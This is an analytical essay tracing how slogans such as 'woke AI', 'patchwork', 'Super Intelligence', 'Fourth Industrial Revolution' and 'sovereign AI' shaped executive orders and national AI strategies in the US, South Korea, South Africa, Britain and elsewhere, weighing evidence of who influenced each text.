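Dean Ball had to negotiate the AI Action Plan with many agencies, which were still free not to act on its recommendations. A slogan can have more effect if the president likes it. Between July 2025 and September 2026, Trump signed executive orders based on three slogans: "woke AI", the "patchwork" of state laws and "Super Intelligence". Direct access to Trump mattered in all three cases. Direct access to a leader usually leaves fewer records than any other channel, but here some of the people involved described their part in public, somebody leaked a draft, and Trump tried out one of the slogans on social media.

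### "Woke AI"

In February 2024 Google released an image generator in its Gemini AI. When people asked it for an American Founding Father, it produced pictures of Black, Latino and Native American men. It also drew ethnically diverse Vikings. Google apologised and said Gemini had overcorrected for diversity, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

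David Sacks, then a venture capitalist and a host of the *All-In* podcast, said at the time that Google's AI tool couldn't give accurate answers because "it's been so programmed with diversity and inclusion". *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) reports that Google quickly fixed the tool. The story of "Black George Washington" lasted much longer, and Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance took it up. By July 2025 Sacks was the White House AI czar, and his podcast co-hosted the event at which Trump launched the action plan and signed an order against "woke AI".

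Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) credits the order's design to Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who came from Andreessen's firm. It isn't clear which parts were Krishnan's. The role of an outsider, Christopher Rufo, is better documented. Rufo, a conservative activist who campaigns against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, wrote in City Journal that Sacks had contacted him several weeks before the signing to ask how to define "woke AI" and what principles would stop the government from buying it. Sacks confirmed this on X, writing that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo". An Associated Press story republished by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, quotes the post.

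This testimony is good evidence because Sacks and Rufo gave the same account within days of the signing, and Sacks credited Rufo with work he could have claimed as his own. But Sacks had already decided to act when he asked Rufo for a definition, so Rufo probably influenced the order's wording and had little to do with the decision to issue it. Rufo's article contains the same list of "woke" ideas as the order because he was quoting the finished text, so the match is not further evidence of his influence.

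*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) uses the word "woke" only in its title. The order requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

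Trump gave the White House budget office 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the two principles. Every language model contract signed after that must include them. If a vendor breaks them, fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time and loses the contract, it must also pay for removing its system. But the budget office must let vendors meet the neutrality rule's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It must also allow for technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive, and it can make exceptions for national security systems.

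The order therefore requires less than the slogan suggests. A developer whose model leans left because of its training data has not intentionally encoded that leaning, and one that did might still comply by disclosing it. The truthfulness rule has no exception for disclosure, but agencies would have to decide what counts as a truthful answer on disputed subjects.

Rufo argued for the order on the grounds that every AI company chooses values for its models and that the government is a large enough customer to influence the choice. The first claim is hard to dispute, since companies publish documents describing the behaviour they want. It is less clear that they choose values in order to favour the left. Some studies have found that popular chatbots give left-of-centre answers to certain policy questions, but AI scholars told Michigan Public there was no proof that any company had designed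 a major chatbot to do so. The Gemini images resulted from a deliberate attempt to show more diversity, though Google evidently hadn't meant the model to depict the Founding Fathers as Black.

Trump's officials also applied the principle unevenly. In the month of the order, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI blamed outdated code that included an instruction to be "maximally based", slang for holding strong opinions however troubling. Days later the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The order's three examples of biased AI are all offensive to conservatives and do not include Grok. Sacks told reporters that of the possible biases, "really DEI is the main one".

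Industry capture is a poor explanation for this order. Few organisations had raised "woke AI" in their comments on the action plan, and a technologist who advises the United Nations said the order was "freaking tech companies out". xAI had marketed itself as an alternative to "woke" competitors and might have gained from the order, but for most vendors it only added conditions on selling to the government. Sacks seems to have brought an existing grievance into a government that was already removing DEI programmes elsewhere.

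On the four-step scale, the order is an instruction. It becomes a legal duty for a vendor once an agency puts the terms in a contract. Sacks exaggerated when he announced that "now it's law", because the order covers only what the government buys and a later president can revoke it.

### "Patchwork" and the case for one federal rule

A "patchwork" of state laws means rules that differ from state to state. People who use the word usually want preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state laws. The word was already common in the comments on the action plan. Just Security found that Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, were among those worried about a patchwork.

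OpenAI (2025) linked the word "patchwork" to competition with China. It argued that states could enforce their AI laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones, so China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage". It also argued that state rules might reduce the amount and quality of data available for training American models.

The best case for a single federal rule doesn't depend on China. Companies sell the same model in every state, and checking it against many different laws is expensive. Google can afford the lawyers more easily than a start-up can. A company may respond by following the strictest state's law everywhere, and then legislators in California make policy for people in Texas who never voted for them. States also lack the federal government's classified information about threats from AI.

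The usual reply is that nobody has offered such a rule. A moratorium would stop states from enforcing their laws without replacing them with a federal law, which would free companies from regulation in every state. The figures used to show the size of the patchwork, OpenAI's 781 and the later "over 1,000", are also misleading because they count bills introduced, most of which never become law. In the December order, Trump called state regulation "by definition" a patchwork of 50 regimes, but this would be true only if all 50 states passed different laws. Congress can override state laws if it objects to Californians making policy for Texans.

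In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The vote shows that this version of preemption had almost no support, though some senators who opposed it might accept a federal law with real requirements.

### The leaked draft and the signed order

On 18 November 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that "overregulation by the States" was threatening growth. The next day a draft executive order leaked. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, called it "as much a political screed as a policy document". House Republicans were then considering a new moratorium in the annual defence bill. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the White House apparently paused the order while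 Congress again failed to pass a moratorium. Trump signed a revised text on 11 December.

Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* lists several of the cuts from the draft, and the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the final wording.

| Subject | Leaked draft, November 2025 | Signed order, December 2025 |
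|---|---|---|
| The problem | A "patchwork regulatory framework" and over 1,000 state bills | A "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" |
| Who is to blame | People with a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Nobody in particular |
| California's AI safety law | Criticised as burdensome and based on speculation | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Might force models to "embed DEI" and give false results | Might force models to give false results |
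| State laws that the proposed federal law must leave alone | None listed | Child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI |
| Conditions on other federal grants | Agencies decide | Agencies decide after consulting Sacks's office |

The revision kept "patchwork" but dropped more aggressive language, including the charge of regulatory capture, possibly because "patchwork" describes a problem without accusing anyone. A governor who dislikes the technology industry can still agree that 50 sets of rules would be a nuisance. The new exemptions look like concessions to the governors and members of both parties who had objected to preemption. Without testimony from the drafters, it's impossible to say which objection led to which change.

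"The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop," Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said of the draft. The order therefore used lawsuits and funding conditions to put pressure on states. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The order also directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios to write a proposal for Congress.

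Hendrix notes that the threat to broadband money came from a version of the moratorium that Congress debated that summer. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this "obvious overreach" because the Senate had rejected the same idea 99 to 1 (MLex's *AI group blasts leaked draft White House order* (2025)).

This order also used the "woke AI" framing, in different words. Trump wrote that some states required companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. This gave the federal government a possible legal argument against Colorado's anti-discrimination law, based on a framing that began with pictures of the Founding Fathers.

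One legal argument in the order may have come from the firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, states cannot excessively burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. In September 2025 the firm argued that this doctrine limits state AI laws. Two months later the draft directed the task force to sue on the same grounds, and Transformer found that the provision "closely resembles" the firm's idea. The firm had an opportunity to be heard because Krishnan had been one of its partners. But the match is weak evidence of the firm's influence, because any government lawyer seeking to challenge a state law would think of this doctrine.

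The evidence that companies influenced the order is still stronger here than with "woke AI". Companies publicly asked for preemption, the order uses their word "patchwork", and the White House tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do. But companies did not get all they wanted, because state laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted. Sacks's office also appears in all six sections that give instructions, and lobbyists did not need to persuade him. The order counts as an instruction on the four-step scale, and would move to the top step if the government withheld broadband money from a state.

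### The order that Trump postponed

Direct access can also stop a text, at least for a while. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials had spent weeks negotiating it after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily given the government their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing ceremony when Trump called it off.

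Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Sacks had left his White House post in late March, but Kahn relays reports in *Fortune* that Sacks still attended official briefings that week and said he wouldn't oppose the plan. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and slow down new models, and that a later government could easily make it compulsory.

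Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way of" the American lead over China and everybody else. One of Axios's sources gave a simpler reason, that the president "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks may have mainly reminded Trump of what he already thought about a text Trump's own officials had negotiated.

The phone calls had more effect that day than an open letter from earlier in the week by Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives. They urged the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release, and Gizmodo reports that they also asked him to sign the order. A poll published the day after the calls found that 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release, though the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, had commissioned it.

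Trump signed a revised order in private 12 days later, on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found just two notable differences. Companies could now give the government up to 30 days of early access instead of 90, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

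The order explicitly rules out licensing and mandatory approval before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That addresses what Sacks said he feared, although BGR does not list it among the changes. The National Security Agency still decides which models are advanced enough to be covered. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", even though it introduces a new system of government testing.

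This case comes closer than most to showing what a document would have been like without a particular intervention, because a finished text existed before three people objected and a slightly different text followed. The comparison is imperfect because officials and other companies were also pressing for changes, and some in the industry had wanted the period cut to 14 days. The calls very probably caused the postponement and may have contributed to the shorter window, but they did not stop the government from setting up the system.

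The AI companies were divided, as they had been over the action plan. The president took Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls that week and was already inclined to agree with them.

### "Super Intelligence"

"Super Intelligence" went from a speech to an executive order in about a week. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. "It's not fake. It's actually amazing," he said (Schwartz, 2026, *'Artificial' or 'super'?*). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", apparently without an option to keep the old name. "Super intelligence" got 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

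On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The stated reason is that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the old term. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

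Researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order defines "Super Intelligence" far more broadly, as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals people have set, so a program that suggests films would qualify. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording. Dickey concludes in *AI by any other name?* that the order creates a terminology problem for organisations but does not change their legal definitions for now.

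Trump's order could make debates about AI risk harder to follow, because it gives officials the same name for a spam filter and for the technology that safety campaigners want to ban. It may not have been meant to confuse the issue. In December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, predicted that Congress would keep saying "artificial intelligence" unless it was discussing a model close to superintelligence in that older sense.

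Trump gave Kratsios, his science adviser, until 28 November, a period of 60 days, to draft a proper definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. No new definition appears to have been published by 6 December, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old statutory wording. Kratsios may have sent a draft to the White House or Congress privately.

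Giella found that officials had mostly complied but that several agencies used both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure AI supply chains, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. When the Energy Department announced Genesis Mission awards for Super Intelligence, half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names, including MAESTRO, short for "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization".

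The order does not bind the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order the day after Trump's telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". In early December he was a little more cautious about the new one, telling reporters that the technology "might be too super" at times.

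On the four-step scale, the order counts as an instruction, the same step as the orders on "woke AI" and state laws. But it only tells agencies to use a phrase, and doesn't require them to buy, test or fund anything differently, whereas a company can lose a contract under the order on "woke AI".

It is also the clearest case of one person influencing the wording of government documents. Without Trump's speech, the Energy Department would almost certainly have described its awards as AI research. It is less clear where he got the phrase, since technology executives had been writing about superintelligence for years. None of them needed to lobby for the order, which gave their companies' products a more flattering name and imposed no new obligations on the companies.

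## "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and "sovereign AI": slogans adopted by many countries

President Trump ordered American agencies to write "Super Intelligence", but California refused the next day to do the same. Governments adopted "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and "sovereign AI" although nobody could order them to. The first slogan came from Klaus Schwab, then head of the World Economic Forum, which runs conferences, and the second owes much of its popularity to the chip company Nvidia.

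### Schwab's four revolutions

In December 2015 Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, published an essay called "The Fourth Industrial Revolution" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that steam, electricity and computers had each started an industrial revolution, and that a fourth was now beginning as digital, physical and biological technologies merged. He wrote that it would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work and relate to one another" (Schwab, 2016, *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, a version republished by General Electric). The Forum, which brings politicians and executives together every January in Davos, Switzerland, made the idea the theme of its 2016 meeting and announced a book by Schwab a few days beforehand (World Economic Forum, 2016, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All*).

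The German government introduced "Industrie 4.0" in 2011 as a policy for factories whose machines communicate with each other. Schwab later extended the idea from factories to the whole of society.

"Fourth Industrial Revolution" works as an argument for a national strategy only if the new technologies add up to one historic break, countries that adopt them early gain a lasting advantage, and governments can affect who adopts early. Not everyone accepts the first premise. The writer Jeremy Rifkin thinks the world is still early in the third industrial revolution, according to Korea Information Society's *"Fourth Industrial Revolution" fever in Korea* (2017). But a minister can argue for faster broadband without relying on that premise.

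The word "Fourth" probably helped the slogan spread, because it suggested a second chance for countries that had missed the earlier revolutions. Schwab (2019), in *Foreword*, quotes India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as saying that India was under colonial rule during the first two and struggling with the aftermath of independence during the third, but "will not remain untouched by the fourth". Schwab had an interest in showing that leaders had taken up his concept, but the quotation does show that Modi used it and adapted it to Indian history.

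### South Korea

South Korea first took notice when the Forum made the Fourth Industrial Revolution the theme of Davos in January 2016, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *South Korea’s Science and Technology* (2024). Two months later AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, and Korean media began mentioning the revolution much more often. Candidates in the 2017 presidential election then included it in their pledges. The winner, Moon Jae-in, set up a Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution that October, and his ministries published a response plan in November.

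OECD's *Plan to Respond to the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Innovative Growth* (2025) lists an estimated budget of €1 billion a year for the programme, which it dates from 2018 to 2022. The money covered self-driving cars and biotechnology as well as AI. In a speech reproduced in the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Moon said the next year's budget earmarked 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI, 50 percent more than before. He also promised a system of "approve first, regulate later". The strategy puts AI "at the center" of the revolution.

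It is much less clear that the slogan led to the funding. Kim (2021) argues in *Promoting the ICT Industry for the future with fears from the past* that political and business leaders used the slogan to promote the information technology industry and justify deregulation, appealing to a fear that Korea would fall behind and be colonised again. In this account the slogan served as a justification, and the government's stated reasons are consistent with that. The 2017 plan cited years of low growth and worsening social problems, both of which Korea would have had even without Schwab's essay.

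The AlphaGo match could instead explain the spending on AI. The Japanese agency cites an article from April 2016, a month after the match, whose headline said that the president had ordered greater investment. The match and the Davos meeting were too close together for timing alone to separate their effects.

In July 2022, soon after Moon left office, his successor's government decided to abolish the committee, according to Kim Bong-su's *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*. The slogan had given South Korea's AI policy a name and a committee, but the country continued to support AI without either.

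### A passage in South Africa's Government Gazette

The strongest textual evidence comes from South Africa. In December 2018 its government published terms of reference for a commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, with a paper explaining the idea. The passage on government repeats several of Schwab's sentences almost word for word without naming him. It says regulators must reinvent themselves "so they can truly understand what it is they are regulating", and that new technologies will let citizens voice opinions, coordinate their efforts and "even circumvent the supervision of public authorities".

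That last phrase is an odd thing for a government to write about itself, so coincidence is very unlikely. The essay was three years old by then, so the drafters must have taken the sentences from it, though possibly through a consultant's report that had copied Schwab. In process-tracing terms, this is smoking-gun evidence that the essay influenced the text.

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a "Digital Industrial Revolution Commission" in his 2018 State of the Nation address. Officials later "resolved to rename it", according to the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services' *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). Schwab's phrase replaced a similar one on a body that the president already wanted. Ramaphosa's original name may also have owed something to Schwab, but the document doesn't give its origin.

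The terms of reference required the commission to write a national strategy, advise on skills and infrastructure, and meet twice a year. It was given no budget and was asked to "mobilise resources". This counts as an instruction on the four-step scale, though the instruction was to produce recommendations.

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution began work in May 2019, and its leaders gave President Ramaphosa their report in August 2020, according to The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). The commission's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) says that members had studied other countries' strategies for lessons. It also says that the state was short of money, and suggests using government purchases to create a market for new industries.

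Daily Maverick's *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article comparing South Africa with Denmark, calls the concept a global template and "the ideology of Davos Man". That description fits the 2018 paper better than the 2020 report, in which the commission used the foreign slogan to talk about a domestic grievance. The report discusses poverty, unemployment and inequality at length, and cites Mapungubwe, a medieval southern African kingdom that traded gold, to argue that industrial skill was not a European import. It says that an "interrupted history" had kept South Africa from the full benefits of earlier industrial revolutions, which is similar to Modi's point about India.

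### Four meanings of "sovereign AI"

Sovereignty normally means a state's final authority over its own territory. Applied to AI, the word can mean at least four things, and a country can have one without the others.

| What the country owns or controls | What it gains | What it may still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | A say in who uses them and for what | Chips, spare parts and software |
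| Models | Systems suited to its languages, which no foreign company can withdraw | Computers to train and run them |
| Data | A say in who may train on its records and archives | Companies able to process the data |
| Legal control | Its own courts and regulators have the last word | Cooperation from firms that also answer to another government |

A data centre in Toronto could use American chips, be run by an American cloud company and be subject to American demands for data. It would count as sovereign in the first sense only if Canadians owned it, and would hardly count in the fourth. A government that rents foreign computers to train its own model has the reverse problem.

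Nvidia began promoting "sovereign AI" to investors in late 2023. On an earnings call, the company told analysts that "many countries are awakening to the need to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure", a remark that The Stack, a technology news site, attributed to the chief executive, Jensen Huang. In February 2024 Huang spoke at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account, reports that he said every country needs to own the production of its intelligence. Over the previous six months he had met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam.

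In Dubai, Huang first argued for sovereign AI on the grounds of data and culture, saying that it "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". When the Emirati AI minister asked what the leader of a developing country should do, Huang stressed building infrastructure and said, "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard." On the same day, a Dubai government company announced an agreement to build a data centre with Nvidia.

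The cultural argument has some merit. Nvidia's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers Using LLMs* points out that India's constitution recognises 22 languages and that only about a tenth of its people speak English. A model that works badly in Tamil or Marathi is of little use to many Indians, and an American company may not find it worth improving. But this is a reason to have better models and data, and a country could adapt a freely available model on rented machines for much less than the price of a national data centre.

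When a country pursues AI sovereignty by buying chips, Nvidia is the first and surest beneficiary. Its results show revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. National customers also matter to its investors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned Humain, a Saudi AI company, three times on one earnings call (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*). The buying country gains too, because its universities and start-ups get computing power they might not otherwise afford. But it still depends on its supplier and on Washington, which decides where American chips may go.

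### Whether Nvidia put the phrase in government plans

Canada, India and Britain now have programmes that use the word "sovereign". Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for computing power, under what became the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. India has funded start-ups to build what it calls sovereign language models. These programmes rank at the top of the scale because they have funding.

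The Canadian budget came about two months after the Dubai speech, and Huang had met Canadian leaders before that, so Nvidia had access at the right time. But Canadian researchers had their own reasons to want more computing power, and the government could have heard about the shortage from any university. Nvidia's *Canada Goes All In on AI* says the company joined technology leaders in Montreal "to Shape Sovereign AI Strategy". A supplier has every reason to describe itself that way, so the post shows little more than that Nvidia claimed credit.

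Europeans were also using similar language long before Huang. France and Germany had talked for years about "digital sovereignty", mostly because they worried about American cloud companies. In April 2023 the British government said that its new AI taskforce would help to secure "sovereign capabilities". Huang may have given officials a shorter phrase for something they already wanted, and he also told them what to buy to get it.

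Nvidia's post about Dubai was originally titled "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". By August 2026 Nvidia had retitled it "Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". The company has not explained the change, and it had still used the old term in a headline about Britain in June 2026. Anyone tracing the slogan from the current page alone would conclude that Huang hadn't used it in Dubai.

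### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

In the British plan, the author's influence is hard to separate from that of a think tank with similar views. In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been vice-chair of the 2023 taskforce, to write a plan for AI. The government published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025 and promised to take forward all 50 recommendations. They included a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, zones with easier planning permission for data centres, and a national data library.

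Clifford also proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would work with companies to give Britain a stake in the most advanced AI. The plan said Britain should be an "AI maker, not just an AI taker". Here "sovereign AI" means having successful AI companies of one's own, a fifth meaning in addition to the four in the table. Ministers later promised the unit up to £500 million.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had been making a similar case since at least June 2023. In its papers, it called for more public computing power, for treating public data as a national asset and for using AI throughout government. All three ideas are in Clifford's plan.

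Critics of the institute point to its funding. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found in 2025 that Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, had given or pledged it at least £257 million since 2021. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments, so it could profit from a national data library. The institute says that it and Oracle are separate organisations and that it keeps its intellectual independence. Ellison's money let the institute publish more and meet more ministers, much as Open Philanthropy's grants did for people worried about extinction, but the funding doesn't show that Oracle wrote any of the proposals.

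The shared proposals are weak evidence that the institute influenced the plan. Labour's June 2024 manifesto had already promised a national data library and fewer planning obstacles to data centres, so Clifford could have taken both from the party that hired him. The institute was close to Labour and may have influenced the manifesto, but that would need separate evidence.

Computing power is a more revealing case because the government changed its mind. In August 2024 ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects they had inherited, including £500 million for AI research. Five months later they accepted the twentyfold increase that Clifford proposed. The institute had argued for more computing power throughout but had not prevented the cut. Clifford's commission was the new factor in those months, which suggests that he persuaded ministers, or at least gave them a reason to reconsider.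 However, ministers had said that their predecessors never funded the projects, so they may have objected more to the missing funding than to the projects themselves.

Clifford also had interests, since he had co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups, but that alone doesn't make the plan a case of capture.

### How alike national strategies are

The largest recent comparison is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had a national AI strategy. They excluded texts that were unavailable or not in English, then recorded the goals, methods and principles in the remaining 74 national strategies and in three regional ones.

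| What the strategy includes | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fifty-nine governments aim to lead in AI, although some, such as Kenya's, want to lead only their own region. Nearly every government (68) promises ethical AI, but fewer than a third (23) make human rights a goal. Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have agreed on the language of ethics without agreeing on what to do about it, and warn of "ethics washing".

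Faveri and Bhasin's counts show that strategies are alike, but they are weaker evidence that strategies are becoming more alike. They charted how many strategies contained each item each year, which depends on how many strategies came out that year. Eighteen of the 74 strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017. Percentages would normally correct for this, but Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that three strategies are too few for a meaningful percentage. Counting only English texts may also exaggerate the similarity, since governments often write or translate these with foreign investors and diplomats in mind.

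Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, asked whether governments choose tools that match their goals. They found that the more coherent strategies backed economic goals with strong funding for innovation, while ethical goals often lacked matching rules. This agrees with Faveri and Bhasin but adds little support, because the paper gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies, and readers can't check the result without knowing which countries it covers.

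### Telling copying from coincidence

Neither study explains why the strategies are similar, and Faveri and Bhasin say the causes "remain underexplored". Governments may copy each other, rely on the same consultants and international bodies, or face the same problems and reach the same answers.

Countries' similar problems could explain most of the numbers in the table. Any government writing about AI in 2019 would probably have supported research. If similar problems are the whole explanation, countries in similar circumstances should make similar choices even when their officials have never met, but describe them in different words.

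Copying leaves more specific traces, such as details that make sense in the original but not in the new document. The South African passage is a good example, though its drafters copied from an essay rather than another government. Officials may also say which countries they studied, as the South African commission did when it listed lessons from abroad. But a ministry can study a neighbour's strategy without following it, and may even decide to do the opposite.

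If countries shared advisers, the same figures would appear in their strategies even when they had little contact with each other. South Korea's strategy used forecasts from the consultancies McKinsey and PwC and from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The South African paper drew on the consultancies BCG and Roland Berger, and on a World Economic Forum assessment that placed 25 of 100 countries in a "leading" group and South Africa among the "nascent" ones. It also repeated an estimate that 65 percent of children starting primary school would work in jobs that did not yet exist. A number that hard to justify helps an investigator trace sources, because if it appeared in ten strategies, their drafters almost certainly didn't each work it out themselves. Contracts and acknowledgements could then show whether a consultant carried it between ministries or the drafters had all read the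 same report.

Faveri and Bhasin found that African Union members' AI strategies match their regional strategy more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic countries' strategies match theirs. They suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the regional text as a template. That is plausible for Kenya, which published its strategy in 2025, after the African Union adopted the regional one in July 2024. But Mauritius published its strategy in 2018 and Egypt in 2021, so neither can have followed the finished regional text, though the drafters of that text could have borrowed from them. Comparing the African strategies published before and after the regional one would be a good test of the template explanation. If the earlier ones match it as closely as the later ones do, the explanation loses much of its support.
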